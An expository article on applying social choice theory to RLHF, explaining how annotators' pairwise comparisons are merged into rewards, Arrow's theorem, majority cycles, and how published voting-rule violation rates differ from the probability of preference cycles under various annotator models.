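# Impartial-culture violation rates and preference cycles in AI training from human comparisons

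## Merging many people's comparisons, and why majorities can run in a circle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or tact. The people who make these judgements, called annotators, often disagree. Training needs a single signal, so their comparisons must at some point be merged into one score for each response.

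Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with this kind of merging. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for merging rankings, not only majority rule, must break at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions on some set of rankings. His theorem leaves open how often this happens. Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow’s conditions*, estimated the frequency for elections with three candidates, and Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, extended the work to six, using voters with randomly drawn rankings. Many of the resulting percentages are high, but they measure how often voting rules break Arrow's conditions, not how often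 annotators' merged preferences run in a circle.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher numbers.

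An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers usually keep only which response won. Sometimes annotators rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Since K responses contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. AI models now also supply many comparisons because they are far cheaper than people, though Lambert judges that they have not completely replaced human annotators.

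Developers can do some of the merging before they fit a reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public dataset in which three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses. The developers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart in strength of preference. Other developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. Without either step, conflicting comparisons stay in the data and the fitting procedure has to reconcile them.

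That procedure usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. To find the rewards, developers minimise the log-loss, a sum over all comparisons in the data:

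loss = Σ log[1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, an annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and one who picks B adds 1.31. Fitting moves the gap between the scores toward the value that minimizes the total loss. If two thirds of annotators prefer A, and no other comparisons affect these scores, the best gap is log 2, about 0.69.

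Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this way of fitting treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When annotators want different things, the fit works as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

The last step uses the reward to train the language model. In the classical version, developers look for the model that maximises

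average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β is a setting that controls how hard the training pushes toward high reward. At the exact optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward). Take two responses that the starting model produced equally often, with a reward gap of 0.69. At β = 1 the trained model favours the better one by 2 to 1; at β = 10 it does so by about 1,000 to 1. A two-thirds majority among annotators can therefore become near certainty in the finished system, which is one reason to care about how the merging works.

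### Three annotators and a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but when the responses are compared two at a time, two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
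| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Whichever response a developer declares best, two of the three annotators prefer the same other response, and no reward that assigns one number to each response can match all three majority preferences.

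Larger sets of responses can have longer cycles, but checking triples (sets of three responses) is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair ties, any set of responses with a cycle also has a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

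A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and one can exist even when majority preferences contain a cycle. With three responses and no ties, there is either a Condorcet winner or a cycle. With four, there can be both, since majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but also prefer D to all three.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's result applies to rules that turn a profile, the list of every annotator's ranking, into a collective preference. The conditions are defined for whole profiles, but training data seldom contain one because most annotators see only a few pairs. The precise versions of the conditions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with annotators and responses in place of people and alternatives.

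| Condition | In plain words | Precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule copes with whatever annotators happen to prefer. | The rule returns a result for every possible profile. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single annotator always gets their way. | There is no annotator d such that, for all x and y and on every profile, the group ranks x above y whenever d does. |
| Unanimity | If everybody agrees about a pair, the group agrees too. | If every annotator ranks x above y, the group ranks x above y. |
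| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The group's order of two responses does not hinge on a third. | If each annotator orders x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the group orders x and y the same way in both. |
| Transitivity | The collective preference is a ranking, perhaps with ties. | If the group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. |

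**Arrow's theorem.** With at least three responses and at least two annotators, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Deciding each pair by majority meets the first four conditions but fails transitivity, as the three annotators above show. A reward model's rankings are always transitive, because its rewards are numbers and numbers can't form a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, any procedure that turns every profile of rankings into rewards must therefore break one of the other conditions.

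Unlike the rest of the list, IIA is a claim about two profiles, the one the annotators actually have and another they might have had. Anyone can check transitivity, for example, from the group's preferences on one profile.

### Four voting rules on one profile

If three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then majorities of 3 to 2 prefer A to B and A to C, and all five prefer B to C. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner.

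| Rule | How it works | Result on this profile |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Puts x above y if more annotators prefer x to y than y to x. | A, B, C |
| Borda count | With m responses, gives m points for each first place, m−1 for each second, down to 1 for each last, and orders by total. | B (12), A (11), C (7) |
| Copeland | Gives 1 point for each head-to-head win and ½ for each tie, and orders by total. | A (2), B (1), C (0) |
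| Ranked pairs | Sorts head-to-head results by margin and locks them in from the largest down, skipping any that would close a circle. | A, B, C |

Pairwise majority, Copeland and ranked pairs are Condorcet-type rules because they use head-to-head results, and here they agree. Borda is a positional rule, which scores options by their places in the individual rankings. It puts B first because two annotators place A last, while nobody places B lower than second.

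The same profile shows how Borda violates IIA. If the two annotators who ranked B, C, A change their minds only about C and now rank B, A, C, all five annotators still order A and B as before. But A now has 13 points and B has 12, so Borda reverses the group's order of A and B. There is no cycle before or after the change.

These rules matter for AI training because reward fitting comes close to two of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and the freedom to assign any reward to any response, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses as Borda does, by how often each beats a randomly drawn rival. If developers first replace each pair's comparisons with the majority's choice, the fit orders responses as Copeland does. Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs always return a transitive order but can break IIA, which pairwise majority never does.

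### Two ways to draw annotators at random

How often a rule breaks a condition depends on how often each profile occurs, and two assumptions about this are most common in the literature. Under impartial culture (IC), each annotator's ranking is drawn independently, and every strict ranking (one without ties) is equally likely. With m responses there are m! strict rankings, so each has probability 1/m!. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every split of the annotators among the possible rankings is equally likely, where a split is the number of annotators who hold each ranking.

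IC and IAC differ even with two annotators and three responses. Each annotator can hold any of six rankings, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, each with probability 1/36 under IC. If we ignore which annotator holds which ranking, only 21 splits remain, 6 in which both hold the same ranking and 15 in which they hold different rankings. Under IC, each of the 15 mixed splits has probability 2/36, twice that of a matching split, because the two annotators can swap rankings. Under IAC, all 21 splits have probability 1/21.

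| | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each split with one shared ranking | 1/36 | 1/21 |
| Probability of each split with two different rankings | 2/36 | 1/21 |
| Probability that the annotators agree completely | 6/36, about 17% | 6/21, about 29% |

IAC therefore makes lopsided groups more common than IC does. Under IC, they become rarer as the number of annotators grows, because independent draws with equal chances tend to spread evenly over the rankings. Neither assumption is based on observations of real people. Liu and colleagues use IC to model annotators, and they call it strong and potentially unrealistic in practice but defend it as a natural starting point for the mathematics.

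### The question in exact form

A violation rate is the share of randomly drawn profiles on which a rule breaks a stated condition. Pandit and Cutrone estimated theirs by generating 10,000 profiles for each combination of condition, number of voters, number of candidates and culture, and counting the failures of each rule. Such a rate belongs to its whole setting. Write it as

v(F, X) = the probability that rule F breaks condition X, for n annotators and m responses under IC

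What someone training an AI system would like to know is a different quantity:

c(D) = the probability that the pairwise majorities of n annotators over m responses contain a cycle, when rankings follow the distribution D of real annotators

The violation rate v(F, X) can differ from c(D) because a rule can break condition X without a cycle, as the Borda example showed, and because D need not resemble IC. The first reason alone can produce a very large difference. With three responses and a very large number of annotators, the probability of a cycle under IC is about 8.77 percent, while violation rates in the same setting range from almost zero to 100 percent, depending on the rule and the condition.

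## What the published violation rates count

Almost all the violations that voting theorists have counted are failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which can happen without a preference cycle. A cycle can only show up as a failure of transitivity, and pairwise majority is the only rule in the published tables that ever fails transitivity.

Pandit and Cutrone tested the same 13 rules as Dougherty and Heckelman, in groups of 3 to 10,000 voters, under both IC and IAC. With 10,000 profiles per setting, the typical sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points for a rate near 9 percent and about 0.5 points for a rate near 50 percent.

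All 13 rules accept any profile and none has a dictator, so only unanimity, transitivity and IIA needed testing. Unanimity violations matter only in very small groups. Plurality, for instance, counts only first places, so it ties two candidates whom nobody ranks first, even if every voter prefers one to the other. With six candidates under IC, plurality violated unanimity in 63 percent of profiles with three voters, but in only 0.04 percent of those with ten.

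### How the IIA test works

Because IIA compares profiles, Pandit and Cutrone had to generate something to compare with. For each profile, they did the following:

1. Pick a pair of candidates, A and B, and note how the rule orders them.
2. Draw a new random profile in which as many voters as before prefer A to B, and as many prefer B to A. Everything else about the rankings may change.
3. Apply the rule again. If the group's order of A and B differs, the original profile counts as a violation.
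4. If it does not differ, try again, up to 500 times, and then move on to the next pair.

Take the five-annotator example above, in which 60 percent rank the responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Under Borda, each annotator gives whichever of A and B they prefer a lead of one point, or two points if they place C between them. Let x be the share of the 60 percent who place C between A and B, and y the share of the 40 percent who do. Then, per annotator,

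A's lead over B = 0.6 × (1 + x) − 0.4 × (1 + y)

In the original profile x is 0 and y is 1, so the lead is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and B comes first. If a redraw puts C in the middle for a third of each group, the lead becomes 0.8 − 0.53 = 0.27 and A comes first. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the original profile counts as an IIA violation even though its majorities contain no cycle.

If a share p of voters prefers A to B, the same sum gives A a lead of p − 2(1 − p) in the worst case. This is positive when p is above two thirds, so Borda can't flip the pair. With three candidates, Borda therefore breaks IIA on a large profile whenever at least one pair has a majority of less than two thirds. Under IC with 10,000 voters, every pair is close to an even split, so Borda breaks IIA on every profile. Under IAC, some profiles have majorities above two thirds on all three pairs, and Borda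 doesn't break IIA on those.

The table gives the percentage of profiles on which each rule broke a condition, for three candidates and 10,000 voters.

| Rule | How it orders candidates | IIA, IC | IIA, IAC | Transitivity, IC | Transitivity, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | By first places | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-plurality | By fewest last places | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two | Runoff between the two with most first places | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
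| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the one with fewest first places | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nanson | Repeatedly drops all with average or lower Borda totals | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | By the size of the worst head-to-head defeat | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | By head-to-head wins | 100 | 99.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | Gives 1, ½, ⅓ points for first, second, third place | 100 | 96.93 | 0 | 0 |
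| Coombs | Repeatedly drops the one with most last places | 100 | 85.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | By places, with equal steps | 100 | 84.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly drops the one with the lowest Borda total | 100 | 83.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked pairs | Locks in majorities, largest first | 100 | 75.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise majority | Decides each pair separately | 0 | 0 | 9.19 | 6.34 |

IIA violation rates rise further with more candidates. With four candidates and 10,000 voters, even ranked pairs violated IIA on 98.66 percent of IAC profiles, and with five or more candidates, nearly every rule except pairwise majority violated it almost always.

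### Why the IIA rates are lower bounds

One flip proves a violation, but a violation can still exist when 500 redraws produce no flip. With m candidates and n voters, (m!/2)ⁿ profiles keep every voter's order of a given pair, which is 59,049 profiles for three candidates and ten voters and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for three candidates and 100 voters.

Random redraws tend to miss flips that need an unusual arrangement of rankings. If 65 percent of voters prefer A to B, Borda can put B ahead of A only when hardly any of those voters rank C between the two and more than six in seven of the remaining voters do.

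For Borda, the two-thirds threshold lets us calculate how much the test misses. Under IAC with very many voters, the chance that the three majorities form a ranking and no minority exceeds a share t of the voters is 30t⁵, for any t up to one half. At t = 1/2 this gives 93.75 percent, leaving 6.25 percent for cycles, which matches the limit that Pandit and Cutrone cite from earlier work. At t = 1/3 it gives 12.3 percent. Borda therefore breaks IIA on the other 87.7 percent of profiles, while the simulation found violations on 84.12 percent.

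The gap is wider for ranked pairs, which overrules a majority only when it is the narrowest in a cycle. No voter can agree with more than two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the narrowest can't exceed two thirds. Any majority for A over B of less than two thirds can be the narrowest, for example if the minority all rank B, C, A and the majority splits evenly between A, B, C and C, A, B. So with very many voters, ranked pairs breaks IIA on exactly the same profiles as Borda. These make up 87.7 percent of profiles under IAC, but the test caught only 75.87 percent. Ranked pairs appears better than Borda in the table because its flips are harder to hit by chance.

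The choice of test also explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Dougherty and Heckelman's algorithm, which works only for three candidates, found fewer violations. The difference is around 20 percentage points for Coombs and Copeland under IAC.

There is also a mathematical dispute about Copeland. Dougherty and Heckelman concluded that Copeland cannot violate IIA when a majority of voters have identical rankings. Pandit and Cutrone give a valid counterexample with three voters. Two rank the candidates A, B, C and one ranks them B, C, A, so Copeland returns A, B, C. If one of the first two switches to C, A, B, all three voters still rank A and B in the same order as before, but each candidate now has one win and one loss, and the result is a three-way tie.

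They also reject the earlier study's claim that Copeland breaks IIA more often with an even number of voters than with the odd numbers on either side. Under IC with three candidates, they found violation rates of 97.35 percent for three voters and 73.63 percent for four.

### One profile or two

In the Copeland counterexample, the profile that counts as a violation has no cycle, but the profile Pandit and Cutrone compare it with does. This is typical of Condorcet-type rules such as Copeland and ranked pairs. When there are no pairwise ties and no cycle, these rules return the majority ranking, so a flip cannot occur between two such profiles. With an odd number of voters, their IIA violation rate therefore counts the profiles from which a cycle of the right kind is reachable, and for Copeland that is nearly all of them. Under IAC with three candidates and 10,000 voters, Copeland violated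 IIA on 99.98 percent of profiles, while pairwise majority failed transitivity on 6.34 percent.

The link is even weaker for positional rules. Suppose three annotators all rank A first, B second and C third. Under plurality, B and C tie with no points. If one annotator moved B to the top, B would pull ahead of C, although everyone would still rank B above C, as before. So even complete agreement counts as an IIA violation under plurality, which is how its violation rate can be 100 percent at every group size.

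Borda's rate under IC with 10,000 voters is also 100 percent, whether or not the profile has a cycle. In that setting, we therefore can't infer from Borda's violation of IIA whether the majorities form a cycle. The same is true of a reward model that orders responses as Borda does.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that it is sometimes right to consider hypothetical cases. Some populists hold that an election result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. That principle is meant to hold in possible circumstances as well as actual ones, so Arrow's theorem can count against it even if majority cycles never occur. But Ingham also says that in other applications, whether we should assume that any profile may arise depends on the preferences people are likely to have. The cycle rate among annotators depends on their likely preferences,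 so counting what would happen on other profiles can't determine it.

The distinction also changes how to read Pandit and Cutrone's main finding, that pairwise majority is the fairest of the 13 rules. They base it on the joint violation rate, the share of profiles on which a rule breaks any of the conditions. For three candidates and 100 voters under IAC, the joint rate is 7.23 percent for pairwise majority and 75.66 percent for ranked pairs, the best of the other rules. Pairwise majority's figure is the share of profiles on which its outcome is intransitive, while the figure for ranked pairs comes from IIA violations, in which some other profile could upset the outcome.

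(Their summary of joint rates also lists Copeland at 85.50 percent for this setting, where the full results have 99.98. The lower number is identical to the one for Coombs and is probably a copying slip.)

### Ties in the transitivity rate

Of the published rates, only those for pairwise majority's transitivity failures count cycles. They also count other failures, as the sudden jump between three and four voters suggests. The first three columns of percentages below come from Pandit and Cutrone. The last gives the probability under IC that a given pair splits exactly evenly, calculated from the binomial distribution.

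| Voters | Intransitive, 3 candidates, IC | Intransitive, 3 candidates, IAC | Intransitive, 6 candidates, IC | A given pair ties, IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.54 | 3.57 | 48.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 30.69 | 23.65 | 95.51 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 23.81 | 15.50 | 92.50 | 24.6 |
| 30 | 17.31 | 9.58 | 86.03 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 13.08 | 7.23 | 78.92 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.19 | 6.34 | 68.60 | 0.8 |

If two of four annotators rank A, B, C and the other two rank C, A, B, then all four prefer A to B, but B ties with C and C ties with A. Transitivity covers ties as well as wins, so these two ties require B to rank at least as high as A. It doesn't, so the profile violates transitivity. But the majorities form no cycle, and a developer could give A a reward of 2, C a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 without overruling any majority. Whenever the majorities contain no cycle, some ranking agrees with all of them, however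 many pairs tie.

With three candidates and four voters, the entire 30.69 percent violation rate comes from harmless ties, because cycles are impossible. A cycle would need at least three of the four voters behind each of its three majorities, or nine votes in total. Each voter can support at most two of those majorities, which gives at most eight votes. With three voters, ties are impossible, so the entire 5.54 percent comes from cycles.

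The contribution of ties to the violation rate falls slowly as the number of voters grows. At 100 voters, a normal approximation puts the rate of real cycles under IC between 5 and 6 percent, so ties account for more than half of the 13.08 percent violation rate. At 10,000 voters, ties add only a few tenths of a point.

This matters for annotation because the groups are often small, such as the three to five annotators per pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. Cycles are less likely with four annotators than with three, but the published rate for four is six times as high, so a reader might mistake it for a sixfold risk of cycles.

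The column for six candidates gives the chance of an intransitivity anywhere in the profile. Six candidates contain 20 triples, and a single cycle among the three least popular candidates is enough for the profile to count. Pandit and Cutrone point out that this is why their IC limits for four or more candidates are higher than those of Niemi and Weisberg, who in 1968 counted only the profiles without a Condorcet winner. Under IC, the chance that any particular triple forms a cycle doesn't depend on the number of other candidates, so a rate of 68.60 percent doesn't mean that two thirds of the triples in a dataset would form cycles.

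### Where IIA and cycles do meet

Arrow's conditions are connected to the frequency of cycles only for rules that never violate IIA. If such a rule also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces an intransitive result. Under IC with three candidates and n voters, a single profile has probability 6⁻ⁿ, or about one in 60 million for ten voters.

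In 2002 the mathematician Gil Kalai proved that the rate can't be that low for some rules. He considered balanced rules for three candidates, which under IC rank each candidate in a pair above the other exactly half the time. If such a rule satisfies IIA and is intransitive with probability less than ε, it agrees with a dictatorship on all but a share Kε of profiles, where K is a constant.

Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number of candidates k from three up. Take a rule that satisfies IIA, and suppose that under IC

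- it differs from every dictatorship on more than a share k²ε of profiles, and
- for any two candidates, it ranks each above the other with probability at least k²ε.

Then the probability of an intransitive outcome is at least δ, a positive number that depends on ε but not on the number of voters. Mossel also counts a rule that reverses one voter's ranking as a dictatorship.

The second condition replaces unanimity, which is too weak here. For example, one rule ranks A above B unless every voter prefers B, ranks A above C unless every voter prefers C, and decides between B and C by majority. This rule satisfies IIA and unanimity and has no dictator. But it can be intransitive only if every voter prefers B to A or every voter prefers C to A, and with 20 voters the chance of that is about two in a million.

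In the proof, a voter has influence ε on a pair of alternatives if, with probability ε, the other voters' preferences leave the group's order of that pair up to this voter. Suppose one voter has influence greater than ε on A and B, and another has influence greater than ε on B and C. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) shows that both voters are decisive at the same time with probability at least ε³. Their rankings can then combine in 36 ways, and by Arrow's theorem for two voters, at least one of these gives an intransitive outcome. The probability of an intransitive outcome is therefore at least ε³/36.

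In a large group deciding by majority, no voter has that much influence, so the proof needs more advanced tools. They show that among balanced rules that satisfy IIA and give no voter much influence, majority rule has the lowest rate of intransitive outcomes under IC in the limit, about 8.8 percent. Replacing majority rule with another rule of this type would therefore not make Condorcet's paradox less common.

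The general bounds are useless as estimates. Mossel's first version has δ = exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, so at ε = 0.1 the exponent is −C × 10²¹. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised the bound to C(ε/k²)³ for k candidates, where ε now measures the distance from the nearest IIA rule that is always transitive. Keller also showed that the cube is the best possible power, up to logarithmic factors. For three candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound is C times about 1.4 in a million, and Keller calls the value of C "extremely low".

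Arrow's theorem also raises the question of how often a rule that always returns a ranking must violate IIA. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) lists this as a natural companion to Kalai's question. The computer scientist Noam Nisan sketched an answer on a blog, and Mossel repeats it with corrections.

Let one profile be drawn under IC, and a second at random from those in which every voter orders A and B as in the first. Let η be the probability that the rule orders A and B differently on the two profiles, or the highest such probability if it varies between pairs. Now let a new rule order each pair the way the old rule does on most of the profiles with the same individual opinions about that pair. The new rule satisfies IIA by design, and it differs from the old one on at most a share k²η/2 of profiles. Where the two rules agree,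 the outcome is a ranking, so the new rule is intransitive on at most that share of profiles. By the quantitative theorem, unless the new rule is close to one of the exceptions, such as a dictatorship, it is intransitive with probability at least δ, so η is at least 2δ/k².

Nisan's η treats every redraw equally, whereas Pandit and Cutrone count a profile in full as soon as one redraw flips one pair. For Borda with three candidates and many voters under IC, Pandit and Cutrone's measure gives an IIA violation rate of 100 percent, while Nisan's gives about 15 percent for a given pair. A redraw can change whether a voter adds one point or two to the lead of the candidate they prefer, but not which candidate that is. A's leads before and after the redraw have a correlation of 8/9, and the chance that they have opposite signs is arccos(8/9)/π, or about 15 percent.

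Mossel's later version of the theorem applies when voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, provided every ranking has some chance of occurring. It does not guarantee a minimum rate of majority cycles in every population. If each of 100 annotators has a 50 percent chance of being assigned the ranking A, B, C and otherwise draws one of the six possible rankings at random, then on average 75 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 75 percent prefer A to C. Fewer than one profile in a million then contains a cycle. The theorem allows this because pairwise majority gives almost the same results here as a rule that returns A, B, C regardless of anyone's preferences, which is always transitive.

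## The probability of a cycle when preferences are random

A cycle requires at least three annotators and three responses. Under impartial culture (IC), each of three annotators holds one of six rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. For majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each of these preferences needs at least two votes, or six in all. A ranking can supply at most two of these votes, so each annotator must supply exactly two. Only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B do so, and each must occur once to give all three preferences a majority. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign these rankings to the annotators. The cycle in the other direction also has six profiles, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216 = 1/18, or 5.56 percent.

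Larger groups take more counting. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the known values, which give these cycle probabilities for three responses:

| Annotators | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle under IC (%) | 5.56 | 6.94 | 7.50 | 7.80 | 7.98 | 8.20 | 8.77 |

*Condorcet Proportions and Kelly's Conjectures* (Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin, 1979) proved that the probability of a cycle rises each time two annotators join an odd-sized group. For even-sized groups, the probability approaches the same limit from much lower values, because ties prevent many cycles. Four annotators can't produce a cycle over three responses, and six do so in only 5 of every 1,296 profiles, or 0.39 percent. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) shows how the probability alternates between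 odd and even group sizes, and explains why the limit becomes a good approximation at much smaller sizes for odd groups.

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) gives lower figures. For an odd number n of annotators, the probability of a cycle is exactly (n−1)(n+7) / [16(n+2)(n+4)], which approaches 6.25 percent as n grows (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010, *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*).

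### Where 8.77 percent comes from

The limit under IC depends on how the three pairwise preferences in a single ranking are related. An annotator scores +1 for "A over B" if they prefer A to B, and −1 if they prefer B to A. The same rule applies to "B over C" and "C over A".

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B, C, A | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C, A, B | +1 | −1 | +1 |
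| A, C, B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | −1 | +1 |

No row has three equal signs, because that annotator's preferences would form a cycle. Under IC the rows are equally likely, so each column has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two columns is the average of their product. The product of any two columns is +1 in two rows and −1 in four, so their correlation is −1/3. For example, only one in three of the annotators who prefer A to B also prefer B to C.

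The majority margin on a pair, votes for minus votes against, is the sum of its column over all annotators. By the central limit theorem, the three margins divided by √n approach a joint normal distribution as the number of annotators n grows, and they keep the correlation of −1/3. A cycle occurs when all three margins are positive or all three are negative.

Let q be the probability that two particular margins are both positive. Reversing every ranking flips all the signs without changing the probabilities, so at least two of the three margins are positive exactly half the time. If we add up q for the three possible pairs of margins, we count a profile with two positive margins once and a profile with three positive margins three times. Therefore

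3q = 1/2 + 2 × P(all three positive)

Since cycles in the two directions are equally likely, the last term is the probability of a cycle, which gives

P(cycle) = 3q − 1/2

A little geometry gives q. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of a random point in the plane along two axes, where the point is equally likely to lie in any direction and the angle between the axes is arccos(ρ). Both positions are positive if the point lies in a wedge of 180° − arccos(ρ). For ρ = −1/3 the axes are 109.47° apart and the wedge is 70.53° wide, so q = 70.53/360, or 19.59 percent. Three times that, minus 50 percent, is 8.77 percent. As a formula,

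P(cycle) = 1/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(ρ) = 1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

The economist Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first published this limit in 1952.

### When different people judge different pairs

The correlation of −1/3 arises only because each annotator's ranking affects all three margins. In many preference datasets, different people label different pairs. One group compares A with B, another compares B with C, and a third compares C with A. If all of them have random preferences, the votes of one group tell us nothing about the votes of another. The correlation is zero, and the same formula gives

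P(cycle) = 1/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(0) = 25 percent

The probability of a cycle among three items is exactly one quarter for any odd number of annotators per pair, even one, because each majority is then a fair coin flip. Three flips have eight equally likely outcomes, of which six form a ranking and two form a cycle. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (2022) gives the same count for a three-player tournament, where two of the eight outcomes leave every player with one win. With an even number of annotators per pair, ties lower the probability, to 6.1 percent for four annotators, unless coin flips break the ties.

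Liu and colleagues describe a 1973 model by Jean-Marie Blin in which every pair is a 50–50 choice, and they criticise it for allowing individual preferences that don't form a ranking. If a separate group of annotators judges each of the three pairs, the cycle rate is the same as in Blin's model, even if every annotator is consistent. Each annotator's ranking affects only one of the three majorities, so individual consistency can't make the majorities consistent with each other.

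Many datasets will lie between the two cases. If the three groups are equally large and any two of them share a fraction s of their members, the correlation is −s/3.

| Who judges the three pairs | Correlation | Cycle per triple |
|---|---|---|
| The same large group | −1/3 | 8.77% |
| Large groups, any two sharing half their members | −1/6 | 17.0% |
| Separate groups, with an odd number per pair | 0 | 25% |

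A null model estimates how often purely random preferences would produce cycles, so it has to match the way developers collected the labels. When separate groups of annotators judge each pair, the null rate is 25 percent, and using 8.77 percent instead can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a researcher takes one triple from each of 200 prompts, with different annotators for every pair, and finds 30 cycles, or 15 percent. This is 3.3 standard deviations below the correct null rate of 25 percent, so the preferences are more orderly than chance. A researcher who used 8.77 percent would find the cycle rate 3.1 standard deviations too high and conclude that the annotators' preferences were unusually circular.

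Labels can form cycles at a rate close to 25 percent even when the majority preferences in the wider population aren't circular. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer A to C, the majority preferences form the ranking A, B, C. But with one randomly chosen annotator per pair, the labels form a cycle 22 percent of the time.

### More than three responses

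Published tables for larger sets usually give the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. The first column of percentages below gives the probability that none exists, calculated from Harrison-Trainor's figures for a very large group under IC. The other two columns apply when separate groups judge each pair at random.

| Responses | No Condorcet winner, IC | No Condorcet winner, separate groups | At least one cycle, separate groups |
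|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 68.8% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 31.5% | 81.3% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 41.5% | 93.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |

The figures for separate groups follow from counting coin flips. K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the majorities have 2^(K(K−1)/2) equally likely outcomes. Exactly K! of these are rankings without a cycle, which gives

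P(at least one cycle) = 1 − K!/2^(K(K−1)/2)

A given response wins all its K−1 comparisons with probability 1/2^(K−1), and at most one response can do so. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner is therefore 1 − K/2^(K−1).

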